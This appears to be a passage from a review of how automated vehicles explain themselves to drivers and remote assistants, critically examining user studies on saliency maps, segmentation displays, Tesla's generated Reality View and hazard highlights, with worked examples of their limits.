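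The researchers also checked whether maps with better scores went with better accuracy estimates within each group. Better deletion scores went with better estimates in two of the three groups, but the relation was reversed for several other measures. For example, guided backpropagation maps that scored better on monotonicity, another measure of faithfulness, went with worse estimates. These comparisons cover only 12 classes, so some of the patterns may reflect which classes were hard to judge. Still, a carmaker could not safely substitute the mathematical scores for testing the maps on people.

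Participants' ratings were a poor guide to their performance. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Average satisfaction was about 4 out of 5, and 96% of participants agreed that they had a good understanding of how to use the maps, yet even the best group was wrong about more than a third of the single photographs. Highlights can also raise trust when they contain no information. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting deceptive reviews, in which highlighted words increased people's trust in a model's predictions even when the researchers had chosen the words at random.

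Kares and colleagues had no group without maps, so their study cannot show that any of the three maps was better than no map. They cite work by Colin and colleagues, who tested whether Grad-CAM helped people predict the outputs of three classifiers and found an improvement for only one.

### When a detection box is enough

The experiment closest to driving comes from the psychologist Janet Hsiao's research group. In *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how well 68 people understood Yolo-v5s, a fast object detector, on unusual scenes from real roads. In one task, participants clicked on the vehicles they thought the detector would find and on anything they thought it would mistake for a vehicle. In another, they saw a vehicle the detector had found, then the same image with part of the vehicle hidden under coloured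 noise, and judged whether the detector's output would change.

Between two rounds of these tasks, every participant studied 32 images with the detector's hits marked in green, misses in blue and false alarms in red. Half of the participants could also switch to saliency maps made with FullGrad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM designed for object detectors.

After this training, participants were better at predicting the detector's false alarms (p < 0.001) and how hiding part of a vehicle would affect detection (p = 0.009). The group with maps did not improve significantly more than the group without them on either task. Neither group became better at predicting which vehicles the detector would find or miss. Participants also stopped assuming that the detector performed as they did, but their beliefs about its performance did not become more accurate.

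The study was large enough to find a medium-sized benefit from the maps, but could have missed a small one. It also had no group that repeated the tasks without seeing the detector's results, so practice may explain some of the improvement in both groups.

Qi and colleagues suggest that people already look at the parts of a vehicle that the detector uses. During training, participants' gaze patterns were similar with and without saliency maps. The researchers also ran a deletion test that treated participants' gaze as a saliency map. The detector's confidence fell about as quickly when they removed the areas participants had looked at most as when they removed the areas the saliency maps ranked highest. However, the images in these tasks already had boxes marking the vehicles, which may have guided participants' gaze.

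This explanation fits what a detection box already shows, which is an object's class and location. Most of the evidence that something is a car lies in the car itself, so a saliency map for that detection will mostly colour the inside of the box, where the user is already looking. A map can add more to a classifier's label for a whole photograph, because the label gives no location. Alqaraawi and colleagues show a photograph that their network wrongly labelled "train", in which the map marks edges that resemble rails and so suggests a cause of the error. A map could also add something to a box if the detector relied on the road or buildings around the car.

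Qi and colleagues explained detections rather than driving decisions. A saliency map of the braking output might help show which of many boxes made the car brake, but the experiment did not test this. A car also could not show its user the blue boxes that marked missed vehicles in the training phase, because its software cannot mark a vehicle it has failed to detect. The researchers could mark the misses because they knew where every vehicle was.

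### Perception and attention views on the road

*What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested displays with passengers in real cars on real roads. It used a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a human drives while the passenger experiences the ride as automated. Mixed reality added the displays to the passenger's view. *TimelyTale* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), from the same laboratory, cites a comparison in which passengers' perceptions and behaviour did not differ significantly between this kind of ride and real automation.

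The study had seven display scenarios. According to MIT CSAIL, a computer science laboratory that took part in the study, the perception view highlighted objects such as buses, bicycles and pedestrians. The attention view was a heat map of hazardous areas, produced with a neural network trained on car crash data. A third view combined the two. Each view appeared either constantly or only when the estimated risk was high.

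The perception view improved passengers' ratings of usability, trust, safety and their own situation awareness without adding to their mental load. It also reduced anxiety when shown constantly. The combined view increased confidence in the car's decisions when shown only occasionally. Atakishiyev and colleagues summarise the study as showing that users prefer explanations in risky situations to continuous ones, but this omits the benefit of the constant perception view. Kim and colleagues recommend timing explanations by risk, particularly when passengers have too much information to take in.

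These results are ratings from passengers who acted as Level 4 or 5 users and had no driving to do. The study therefore cannot show whether any view reduced misuse. *TimelyTale* itself argues that explanations should calibrate trust rather than simply raise it.

The study also provides little evidence about saliency maps of a driving model. The heat map marked places that a separate network associated with crashes, while a human decided when to brake. For the passenger, the map therefore worked more like a hazard highlight than an explanation of the braking. If the driver braked for a cyclist while the map highlighted a junction, that mismatch would not make the map unfaithful.

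*Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles* (Kim and Kim, 2025), a summary of this research, concludes that passengers need to know what the car is doing rather than why, and that perception views build trust and situation awareness better than "abstract attention heatmaps". The second conclusion follows from the ratings, but the first goes further than this comparison supports, because the heat map did not give passengers the reason for the driver's actions. They may have preferred the perception view simply because a marked bus is easier to understand than a coloured patch.

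### Where the model looked and why it acted

Even a saliency map computed from the driving model itself would show only where the influential pixels are, not which property of those pixels mattered or what the model inferred from them. Two models can therefore produce the same map for different reasons.

Suppose a pedestrian in a yellow vest occupies one cell of the saliency map. Model A responds to the shape of a person, and model B responds to the yellow. Each model has a braking output of 0.8 and brakes if that output exceeds 0.5. The software covers the cell to measure its influence. Then a second pedestrian appears in a dark coat.

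| | Output for the yellow vest | Output with the cell covered | Score on the map | Output for the dark coat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (shape) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Model B (yellow) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The two maps are identical and perfectly faithful, since the pedestrian's cell caused the braking in both models. A user who sees either map will probably conclude that the car brakes for pedestrians. Model A does, but model B would keep driving towards the person in the dark coat. This may be one reason why people in Alqaraawi's experiment learned from the maps which parts of an animal mattered but were hardly better at predicting the model's output for the next photograph.

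Opposite actions can also have similar maps. One car may stop because a pedestrian is leaning towards the road, while another may continue because a pedestrian is standing still and looking at her phone. The map for the "stop" output in the first car and the map for the "continue" output in the second may both highlight the pedestrian. The user learns that the pedestrian affected the decision, but not whether the software predicted that she would cross.

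An engineer could tell model A from model B by changing the colour of the vest and running both models again. Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend combining maps with measures of how strongly a model responds to a concept across many images, such as how much a nose contributes to the label "cat". The equivalent test for a car would measure how much yellow clothing increases the braking output, but a driver has no time to run either test.

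### Maps as a tool for developers and auditors

Defenders of saliency maps can argue that a map may expose a fault even if it does not fully explain a decision. Engineers can look through hundreds of frames, read the raw scores and black out a suspicious region to see whether the output changes. One odd map is enough reason to investigate, even if others are uninformative.

The most direct evidence for this comes from an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), which Alqaraawi and colleagues describe. Ribeiro's team deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Participants saw some of its predictions and said whether they trusted the model, then saw the same predictions with the image regions that had influenced them. Trust fell after they saw the regions, making this one of the few results in which a map reduced people's trust in a bad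 model.

However, the fault was unusually easy to see, because the classifier had only two classes and the snow was plainly not part of the animal. If a model responded to a pedestrian's vest instead of her shape, the saliency map would still highlight the pedestrian, and users would not suspect a fault.

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran two experiments with text classifiers. In one, participants used explanations to choose which of two classifiers would work better on new data. In the other, they improved a classifier by removing words it should not have relied on. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that neither experiment tested for statistical significance or included a group without explanations, so participants might have done as well without the highlighted words. Engineers' use of VisualBackProp on PilotNet shows that they found such maps worth watching, but they were not compared with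 engineers who had no maps.

The graduates in Kares's study often mispredicted what the classifier would do, so technical education alone does not seem to be enough to read saliency maps well. But about half of them had never used saliency maps before, and fewer than 4% had a lot of experience, so their results are weak evidence about trained auditors.

Auditors also have to choose which maps to examine. Alqaraawi and colleagues found very little research on how to make this choice. A crash investigator knows which seconds of video matter, but someone approving a new driving model may have millions of frames to pick from. If the model relies on a misleading cue only at dusk, an auditor who looks only at daytime maps will not find it.

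## Displays of what the vehicle detects and plans

A user can compare a perception display with the view through the windscreen, but the comparison is useful only if the user knows what the display leaves out. If a pedestrian is standing at the kerb and the display shows nobody, the software may have failed to detect her, or it may have detected her but not shown her.

### From the sensors to the screen

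*Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) divides the work of an automated car into detection, prediction and manoeuvre planning. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), maps and GPS supply the data. Detection finds objects and gives each one a class, such as "pedestrian", usually with a confidence score. Tracking links detections from frame to frame, so the software can treat a pedestrian in two successive images as one person and work out her speed. Prediction estimates where she will go next, and planning sets the car's path and speed.

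Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.8, and tracking estimates that she is moving towards the road at 1.4 metres per second. The prediction stage may estimate a 70% chance that she will cross, and the planner may set a stopping point five metres short of her. A display could show a box around her, an arrow in front of her, or a line on the road that ends before it reaches her. If the detector misses her, the later stages have no data about her, and all three displays look the same as they would on an empty street.

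A detector can output boxes around objects or assign a class to every pixel. The second method, *semantic segmentation*, lets the display colour an object's whole shape. Researchers at Ulm University in Germany have tested such colouring in several studies. For the first, *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) looked at 50 papers with example images and found no common colour scheme, so users who switch displays would have to learn new colours. They chose red for pedestrians and cyclists, blue for vehicles and yellow for signs.

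### What the picture leaves out

Designers usually set a threshold below which the software does not draw an object. Colley, Krauß and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?*, built a display that gave each object a priority from 1 to 10 and hid everything below 5 to avoid clutter. An ordinary pedestrian scored 8 within 20 metres and 6 further away. A vehicle scored 6 within 20 metres but only 4 beyond that, so the display hid a car 30 metres ahead even though the system had detected it. A passenger would not be able to tell from the display whether the system had missed the car.

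The priority scores came from a fixed table of object types and distances, although the researchers told participants that the scores reflected how much attention the vehicle gave each object. The colours therefore resembled a saliency map but did not show what had influenced a driving model.

Smoothing also hides information. Suppose a pedestrian detection is uncertain, and the display draws a box whenever the detector's confidence score is at least 0.5. The table shows the raw score for each of six successive frames, followed by the average of the latest three scores.

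| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Box from the raw score | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Average of three frames | – | – | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Box from the average | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |

When the detector has trouble recognising a pedestrian, the box around that pedestrian flickers. The flicker is irritating, but users can see from it that detection is unreliable. Smoothing removes the flicker, so the box looks just like one around a pedestrian whom the detector recognises with a confidence of 0.95 in every frame.

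Smoothing also delays the display. If the display averages 15 frames from a camera that records 30 per second, and the system detects a child stepping out from behind a van with a confidence of 0.9 in every frame, the average does not reach 0.5 until the ninth frame. The box appears about 0.27 seconds after the first detection, by which time a car moving at 50 km/h has travelled 3.7 metres. The planner may not use the smoothed values, so the car could start to brake before the box appears.

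In the 2021 segmentation study, the Ulm group deliberately left flicker in the display so that viewers could see the software's uncertainty. In a later study, *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025), the group removed pedestrian detections that overlapped almost completely with others to reduce flicker. One of their networks had sometimes detected several implausible bodies for a single person, which made the markings flicker.

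### Displays that make no mistakes

The same picture can appear on a tablet in the dashboard or on the windscreen, directly over the objects outside. In the first experiment of the segmentation study, 32 people watched five videos of a ride through a simulated city, one without a display and four with coloured objects on the tablet or the windscreen. On average, participants rated their situation awareness at 19.56 with the fullest windscreen display, 16.94 with its tablet version and 16.25 without a display. They also gave the windscreen displays better ratings for mental workload. With a tablet, the user has to look down and match each coloured shape to something on the street.

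The windscreen existed only in the simulation. The researchers note that Volkswagen's head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road, produced an image measuring 217 × 88 millimetres, far too small to colour a whole street. A real display would also have to keep each colour aligned with its object as the user's head moves.

In the critical situations study, 20 people sat in a simulated car in virtual reality while a child, a dog or a person with a visual impairment crossed unexpectedly. One ride had no display. The others used a warning on a head-up display, a circle around the person or animal, a band of light that pointed towards them, or the priority display. Average trust was 3.80 without a display and between 5.41 and 5.69 with one, with no significant difference between the four displays. Participants were also more willing to leave the car in control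 when they had any of the displays.

All the displays except the light band also showed a message such as "Vehicle brakes, child on street", so the higher trust may be due to the words rather than the picture. Mental workload was higher with the priority display, which coloured objects throughout the ride, than with the simple warning (6.80 against 3.85 on a 20-point scale). Participants also ranked the priority display lowest of the four.

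Participants also rated how well the car braked and accelerated. The average rating was 4.05 out of 6 without a display and 5.00 with the circle, although the car drove identically on every ride. Drivers who think a car drives better because its display is good could rely on it too much. The study could not test this, because the car handled every crossing correctly and participants had no way to take over.

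Participants in this study estimated how far away the car could recognise a critical situation. Their average estimate was 4.5 metres without a display and between 7.1 and 9.5 metres with one. The displays came on at 17 metres, so they made the estimates more accurate, but even the highest average was little more than half the true distance. In the segmentation experiment with 32 people, no display significantly affected answers to a similar question about detection distance.

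### Real footage with visible errors

The simulation coloured every object correctly, so the Ulm group repeated the segmentation test with a phone video of a drive through the busy centre of Ulm. A neural network coloured the objects in the video, sometimes incorrectly. Each of the 41 participants watched the drive with and without the colours and imagined that the car was driving itself.

Self-rated situation awareness was again higher with the display (21.02) than without it (16.61, p = 0.002). Average trust was almost the same with the colours (3.32) as without them (3.31). Participants rated the car's ability to recognise pedestrians, vehicles and signs higher when they saw the colours, even though the colours exposed its mistakes. One participant, however, wrote that the display had made them realise "how bad the recognition still works".

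This participant described their earlier trust as overtrust, and a display that corrects overtrust helps calibrate trust. The average ratings do not show how many others reacted this way, because gains and losses in trust would cancel out. Colley and colleagues measured situation awareness with SART self-ratings, so the increase does not establish that participants noticed more pedestrians.

### Predictions and planned paths

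The 2022 study was the group's largest, with 216 participants in the United States. It used a similar video from Ulm and varied whether the display coloured detected objects, showed predictions for other road users, and showed the car's own planned path. This gave eight versions, including one with no display, and each participant saw only one. A circle above each pedestrian showed the software's prediction, which could be crossing, staying on the pavement or uncertain. Arrows showed the paths of vehicles, with bluer arrows for more certain paths.

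Showing predictions raised average mental workload from 9.89 to 12.40 out of 20 and ratings of visual clutter from 2.53 to 4.16 out of 7. Participants who saw predictions also rated the car lower at recognising pedestrians (4.51, compared with 5.65). Showing the planned path lowered trust from 3.54 to 3.11 out of 5 (p = 0.001). None of the three displays significantly affected how understandable participants found the system or their overall self-rated situation awareness.

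The combination of displays affected one of the participants' ratings: how clear the reasons for the car's behaviour were. Showing the planned path raised this rating if the display also coloured the detected objects, and lowered it if the display did not. A path that stops short of a crossing shows that the car will brake but not why, and a coloured pedestrian at the crossing suggests the reason.

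Colley and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of overtrust, because participants who saw no display of what the car detected or planned rated it about as highly as the other groups did, or higher. They think it unlikely that this trust was already calibrated, since participants reported only medium interest in automated vehicles and so probably knew little about how they work.

The evidence for this is thin. Interest is a poor measure of knowledge, and the study had no benchmark for how much trust the car deserved. The lower ratings could also come from the display itself. The researchers suggest that participants who disagreed with a predicted intention may have rated the car lower in general. Those who saw predictions did rate its steering lower, although it drove identically in every version. The researchers also drew the arrows for the planned path and the paths of other vehicles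 by hand in a video editor, rather than generating them with driving software, so the drop in trust is weak evidence about whether people trust a real car too much.

The Ulm results suggest that displays raise trust only when they have no visible errors. This would be good for trust calibration, but the studies also differ in their participants, scenes and equipment, and no experiment varied only the number of errors.

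### Unstable displays over repeated rides

Jansen and colleagues tested whether people get used to a flickering display or lose patience with it. They showed 50 people six eight-minute videos, one every morning and evening for three days. The videos followed the same 2.5-kilometre route through Ulm in both directions, like a commute. Newer networks coloured the road users and signs and placed icons above pedestrians to show whether they were likely to cross.

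Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third. Ratings of safety and predictability also rose, while self-rated situation awareness and mental workload did not change significantly. However, every participant saw the display on every ride, so trust might have risen after six journeys without an accident even if there had been no display.

The written comments were more critical. Half of the participants left comments, and 10 of these 25 complained about wrong or missing markings, such as a statue labelled as a person and people at a bus stop whom the software missed. Nine found the colours and flickering distracting or confusing, and one reported headaches. Many comments criticised the pedestrian icons, which kept changing. Four participants wanted more information about what the car would do next, such as its path. Participants ranked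 the colouring of vehicles first among the four kinds of marking.

Jansen and colleagues argue that seeing errors helped to keep growing trust realistic, but their ratings do not clearly support this. Some participants complained that detection was poor in the dark, so if trust had followed performance, it should have been lower on the evening rides. Average trust was instead slightly higher in the evening (3.73, compared with 3.69 in the morning), and participants also rated the detection of vehicles higher. The evening ride came second each day, so familiarity may explain the difference. To test whether trust followed performance, the researchers would have to count the errors in each video and check whether trust fell after the videos with the most errors.

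### Boxes or coloured objects for remote assistants

A remote assistant has more reason than a passenger to check what a car has detected, because the assistant helps decide what the car does next. In *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025) compared displays for remote assistants in an online experiment with 114 people. They recruited participants through a panel of local residents in Germany, LinkedIn and personal contacts, so few are likely to have been trained assistants. Each person watched seven videos in which a driverless car met an obstacle, such as roadworks or an accident, and stopped safely. One group saw boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, another saw the objects coloured in, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

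Boxes can be ambiguous. When one box surrounds several pedestrians, the assistant cannot tell whether the car has detected all of them, and boxes around a cyclist and a pedestrian may overlap. The researchers therefore expected coloured objects to be easier to understand.

| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Neither | Boxes | Coloured objects | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and predictability | 3.13 | 3.18 | 3.17 | 3.08 |
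| Trust | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.20 | 3.16 |
| Complacency | 2.82 | 2.75 | 3.14 | 3.03 |

The displays had no significant effect on understanding (p = .408), trust (p = .748) or situation awareness in any of the seven scenarios. Participants rated all three themselves. The understanding score came from a trust questionnaire rather than from questions about what the car had detected.

Complacency, which here means a person's own view of how closely they need to monitor the automation, differed across the four groups overall (p = .042). Brandt and colleagues found no significant difference between any two groups after correcting for the six comparisons, which lowered the significance threshold to about .008. The overall result weakly suggests that the type of display matters, but it does not show which type is worse. Brandt and colleagues also write in their discussion that complacency was lowest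 with coloured objects, but that group has the highest average in their table. The group sizes in the tables add up to 109, not 114.

The displays had little chance to help in this experiment because the videos stopped when the car did, participants had no decision to make, and the simulated car detected everything. An assistant who has to decide whether a car can safely move off again might benefit from a display that shows the car has missed a cyclist. Brandt and colleagues also cite a study by Schrank and colleagues in which visual aids improved situation awareness in fog and rain, which make the camera image hard to read.

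In semantic segmentation, the colour of a pixel shows the class the software assigned to it. The network also uses the surrounding pixels to choose that class, and it may rely on some parts of an object far more than others. Brandt and colleagues call their coloured objects "saliency mapping" and write that the colour marks the exact pixels the algorithm used, but colouring an object does not show this.

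Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian on a zebra crossing with a confidence of 0.9. Covering her coat lowers this to 0.85, covering the stripes lowers it to 0.5 and covering her legs lowers it to 0.2, so the detector relies mostly on her legs and the stripes. A saliency map would show the legs and stripes brightly and the coat faintly, while the coloured display would show the coat and legs in the same red and leave the stripes uncoloured. The experiment compared these two styles of display.

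### Tesla's Reality View

In November 2026, Tesla began releasing version 15 of its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, which introduced Reality View, a generated video that looks like footage from a drone flying behind and above the car. According to The News' *Tesla rolls out FSD v15 with 'GTA-style' photorealistic Reality View* (2026), it replaces Tesla's abstract wireframe graphics. Members of an early access programme with recent cars received it first, with a wide release planned for December. Drivers still have to supervise the car at all times, so what they infer from the picture affects safety.

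*Tesla Rolls Out “GTA-Style” Reality View For Full Self-Driving* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reproduces Tesla's release notes, which describe a "real-time generative driving visualization" from a virtual camera above the vehicle. According to the notes, a single end-to-end visualization replaces "explicit model signals" and needs less computing power. Explicit signals would be separate outputs, such as the class and position of each nearby car, that ordinary graphics software can turn into shapes. Reality View instead uses a neural network to generate the picture directly.

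Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying that the video uses no game engine and runs on half of one accelerator in the car's AI4 computer. According to TechRadar's *Tesla drivers hail new 'Reality Mode' update*, Musk described a smaller version of one of Tesla's world models, which are networks that learn how scenes change over time, combined with a diffusion model. A diffusion model removes noise step by step until a plausible image remains. Lines and arrows in the video show the car's planned path.

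TechRadar reports that the screen shows the street with a delay of around one second. At 100 km/h, the car travels 28 metres in that time. Musk attributes the delay to limited computing power and expects to reduce it by about 35%, which would still leave roughly 0.65 seconds, or 18 metres. elbalad.news' *ما وجه الشبه بين قيادة سيارة تسلا الذاتية الجديدة ولعبة GTA؟* (2026) gives a rate of 36 frames per second, but a high frame rate makes the video smoother without reducing the delay. A driver who has only a second or two to react to a pedestrian therefore cannot rely on the screen to show her in time.

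BGR's *Tesla's New Feature Gives You A Virtual Reality View Of Your Car* suggests that the view can help users understand how the car perceives its surroundings. DaSilva (2026) treats it as one of the gimmicks that Tesla often includes in major updates, under the headline *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View' Instead Of Paying Attention*.

A more serious problem is that a diffusion model can fill in details that the cameras did not capture, so owners may be unable to tell from the picture what the car has detected. Teslarati's reviewer was very impressed and found the scenery realistic, but noticed shifting textures and thought the road signs showed that the video was generated. An invented but plausible parked car, or a gap in traffic where a motorcycle should be, is much harder to notice than a wrongly drawn sign. With the older graphics, a missing vehicle was at least a clue that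 the software had not detected it, but in a realistic video every part of the scene looks equally certain.

The older graphics did not necessarily show what the driving network used either. An end-to-end network can steer without a list of objects, so a car drawn on the screen did not prove that the network had taken that car into account. Generated video could be closer to what the driving model uses if both start from the same internal data. The release notes mention a vision encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into numbers, which Tesla's cars and robots share. Musk's post about the delay refers to "UVE features", which may be the encoder's output. But the driving model still might not use the information that the video model uses to draw a pedestrian.

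### Testing whether the picture matches the driving model

Comparing the video with the street would show whether the video is accurate, but not whether the driving model uses what the video shows. A better test would change the camera input and record any changes in the video and the planned path. Engineers could take recordings in which a pedestrian steps into the car's path and make a copy of each with the pedestrian edited out. They would run both versions through the software, allow for the delay, and check whether the car plans to slow down only when the pedestrian is present.

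| | The plan responds to the pedestrian | The plan ignores her |
|---|---|---|
| The video shows her | Picture and driving model agree | The picture gives false reassurance |
| The video omits her | The driver cannot see why the car brakes | Both have missed her |

The most dangerous error is to show a pedestrian in the video when the plan does not respond to her. Overall accuracy could be high despite this error. Suppose the plan responds to the pedestrian in 180 of 200 recordings, and the video shows her in all of these and in 15 of the other 20. The video includes her in 97.5% of recordings, but in 75% of those where the car would fail to slow down, a driver who checked the screen would see her and might assume that the car was about to brake.

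The engineers would need to run each recording several times, because a diffusion model starts from random noise and may draw an unclear figure in one run and omit it in the next. They would also need to check that the editing left no traces that could affect the plan, for example by editing out a bin on the pavement as a control. Outside researchers without access to the software could try a cruder test on a closed track, with a soft dummy and a camera pointed at the screen.

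Drivers might rely on the car too much even if the video and the plan agreed in every recording. To measure this misuse, researchers could have people supervise a simulated car that sometimes ignores a pedestrian. The screen would show Reality View, the older graphics or nothing, and the researchers would record how often and how soon people brake.

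## Highlights that draw the driver's eye to hazards

Hazard highlights appear on the windscreen or over a video feed and mark only the few objects that the software ranks as most dangerous, so that the driver looks at them first. If the display marked everything the car detects, the driver would have to work out which objects matter. Because the highlights don't have to explain the car's decisions, designers can add them without knowing how the driving model works.

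### From risk ranking to glance

One simple way to rank objects is by time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. A van 40 metres ahead that the car is approaching at 5 metres per second is 8 seconds away. A car merging from the right, 12 metres away and closing at 4 metres per second, is 3 seconds away. A system that marks anything under 4 seconds away would mark only the merging car. *Effects of an in-car augmented reality system on improving safety* (Fu, Gasper and Kim, 2013) tested a display of this kind, which indicated the time to collision over the vehicle ahead and over merging vehicles.

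A highlight can be *world-referenced*, so it stays on the object as the driver's head moves, or *screen-referenced*, like an arrow that always appears at the bottom of the display. A sudden flash or an expanding ring draws attention even when people try to ignore it, but people have to interpret an arrow before it helps them. *Effects of temporal and spatiotemporal cues on detection of dynamic road hazards* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and colleagues, 2021) reviews laboratory research in which flashes had their largest effect after 100 to 200 milliseconds and arrows after about 300.

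Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, explains the benefit of marks with a standard model of visual search. People inspect objects one at a time and stop when they find the target, which on average happens halfway through. The search time is

T = a + tN/2

where N is the number of other objects, t is the time needed to inspect one, and a is the time needed to respond. A perfect mark reduces this to a + t, because the person inspects only the marked object. With 30 objects and an inspection time of 0.1 seconds, the search itself falls from 1.5 seconds to 0.1.

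The same process can also make drivers miss hazards or notice them late. If a mark leads the driver straight to a cyclist, the driver may stop searching before looking at an unmarked child across the road. If the mark is on a harmless parked car, the driver inspects that car first and notices the real hazard late or not at all. *Attentional tunnelling* is this narrowing of attention to one object or area, so that a person misses other things that matter.

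### Tunnelling with helmet displays

Much of the early evidence comes from military research. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) had 16 people, half of them soldiers, search hilly terrain projected on the walls of a room. Special glasses imitated a helmet-mounted display. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the land mines, and turned into a target symbol once the object was in view. The display never marked the soldiers in the terrain. In 10% of trials, the terrain also contained an unmarked nuclear device close to a tank or a soldier. Participants knew that finding it took priority over everything else.

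Marks made participants much faster at finding mines but had no significant effect on accuracy. However, participants found the nuclear device in only 53% of trials when it was near a marked tank, compared with 72% when it was near an unmarked soldier (p = 0.002). They missed it this often even though the researchers had given it a higher contrast than the other targets.

The experiment may exaggerate the risk that highlights make drivers miss unmarked hazards, because each trial ended as soon as the participant reported one object. Participants who reported the tank first could not go on to find the device, whereas a driver who has spotted a marked cyclist can keep looking. Tanks and soldiers also look different, which could explain part of the gap.

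More reliable marks may make tunnelling worse. In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, the marks were right either every time or 75% of the time. People more often found unexpected targets beside a marked object when the marks were less reliable, presumably because they kept checking the rest of the scene.

Newer results are less clear. Warden ran three experiments, on a desktop screen, with an augmented-reality headset and in virtual reality. Participants searched for a routine target, which was sometimes marked, and a rarer, more important target, which was never marked. Marks made search more efficient in all three experiments, and participants tended to follow wrong marks blindly. However, Warden found only a trend towards missing the important target. The evidence is therefore stronger that people follow wrong marks than that correct marks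 make them miss other things.

### Right and wrong marks on real road scenes

Wolfe and colleagues tested both kinds of mark on dashcam footage of near-collisions. In an online experiment, 100 licensed drivers pressed a key to show whether the hazard was on the left or the right. In some clips, a red ring expanded for 167 milliseconds at the moment the hazard began. Half of these rings were on the hazard and half were on a harmless object on the other side. In other clips, a red bar flashed along the bottom of the picture, which marked when the hazard began but not where it was.

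| | No mark | Ring on the hazard | Ring on another object | Bar without a location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reaction time (milliseconds) | 542 | 479 | 600 | 481 |
| Correct side | 87.1% | 88.2% | 76.1% | 85.2% |
| Wrong side | 12.9% | 11.8% | 23.9% | 14.8% |

A ring on the hazard sped up reactions by 63 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 0.9 metres. This gain is far smaller than expected from the search model for a crowded street, perhaps because a car swerving towards the camera is easy to notice without a ring. The ring hardly changed accuracy. A ring on the wrong object nearly doubled the share of wrong answers (p < 0.0001). Reactions were also slower with wrong rings, but this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

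The bar saved almost as much time as a correct ring, so much of the benefit may come from alerting the driver rather than from pointing at the hazard. The comparison slightly favours the bar, because its timing was always right, whereas participants learned that half of the rings were on the wrong object.

### How reliable marks have to be

These figures allow a rough calculation of when marks help overall. Let r be the share of hazards that the system marks correctly. In the remaining cases, it marks something else and leaves the hazard unmarked. G is the gain in accuracy when the mark is right and L is the loss when it is wrong. The net effect is

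rG − (1 − r)L

which is zero when r = L / (G + L). In Wolfe's experiment, G was 1.1 percentage points and L was 11.0, so the break-even point is 11.0 / 12.1, or about 91%. The table shows the effect on 1,000 hazards.

| Hazards marked correctly | Extra hazards located because of right marks | Hazards lost because of wrong marks | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 55.0 | −49.5 |
| 80% | 8.8 | 22.0 | −13.2 |
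| 91% | 10.0 | 9.9 | +0.1 |
| 95% | 10.5 | 5.5 | +5.0 |
| 99% | 10.9 | 1.1 | +9.8 |

The marks look much more useful when judged by reaction time. A correct mark shortens reactions by 63 milliseconds and a wrong one lengthens them by 58, so people react faster on average if more than 48% of marks are correct. A designer who measured only speed could approve a system that is right half of the time, even though it would cause about 50 extra errors per 1,000 hazards. Wolfe and colleagues also calculated reaction times from correct answers only, so the averages leave out anyone the ring misled into a wrong answer.

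The break-even point of 91% is probably too low. The gain of 1.1 points was not statistically significant, and if the true gain is zero, even marks that are right 99% of the time reduce accuracy. Drivers may also follow marks more readily when they are usually right, which would increase the loss when one is wrong. If the loss were 19 points, the gap Yeh and colleagues found for the nuclear device, the break-even point would rise to about 95%. It would also be about 95% with Wolfe's figures if overlooking an unmarked hazard did twice as much harm as overlooking a marked one. This is plausible because a detector is more likely to miss unusual objects, which the driver doesn't expect either.

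The calculation assumes that every error is a mark on the wrong object, but a system can also fail to show a mark. *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) compared these two kinds of error in a study of 140 people who searched grassland scenes for tanks. The marking was correct 25% to 100% of the time. The system left some tanks unmarked for one group and marked some houses as tanks for the other. False marks hurt performance more than missing ones, and errors did more harm when the objects were far away.

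Participants' ratings of trust and workload changed less than their performance did, so people may not notice how much a bad highlight harms them.

### Marks in driving simulators

Rusch, Schall and colleagues (2013), in *Directing driver attention with augmented reality cues*, found no sign of tunnelling, in which highlights make drivers miss things that aren't highlighted. In their simulator, 27 middle-aged drivers followed a car along rural roads and flashed their headlights as soon as they could identify a pedestrian, vehicle or warning sign at the roadside. On three of the six stretches, broken yellow lines gradually closed into a rhombus around each of these targets. After passing each target, drivers answered a question about what they had seen, sometimes about an unhighlighted object on the opposite side, such as a phone box. They answered an average of 17.26 out of 18 questions correctly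 both with and without the highlights.

Tunnelling was unlikely to appear in this experiment because the lines were visible for 11 to 13 seconds, the unmarked objects always stood right beside the road, and the drivers knew they would be asked questions. Scores were also so close to the maximum that a small difference would have been hard to detect.

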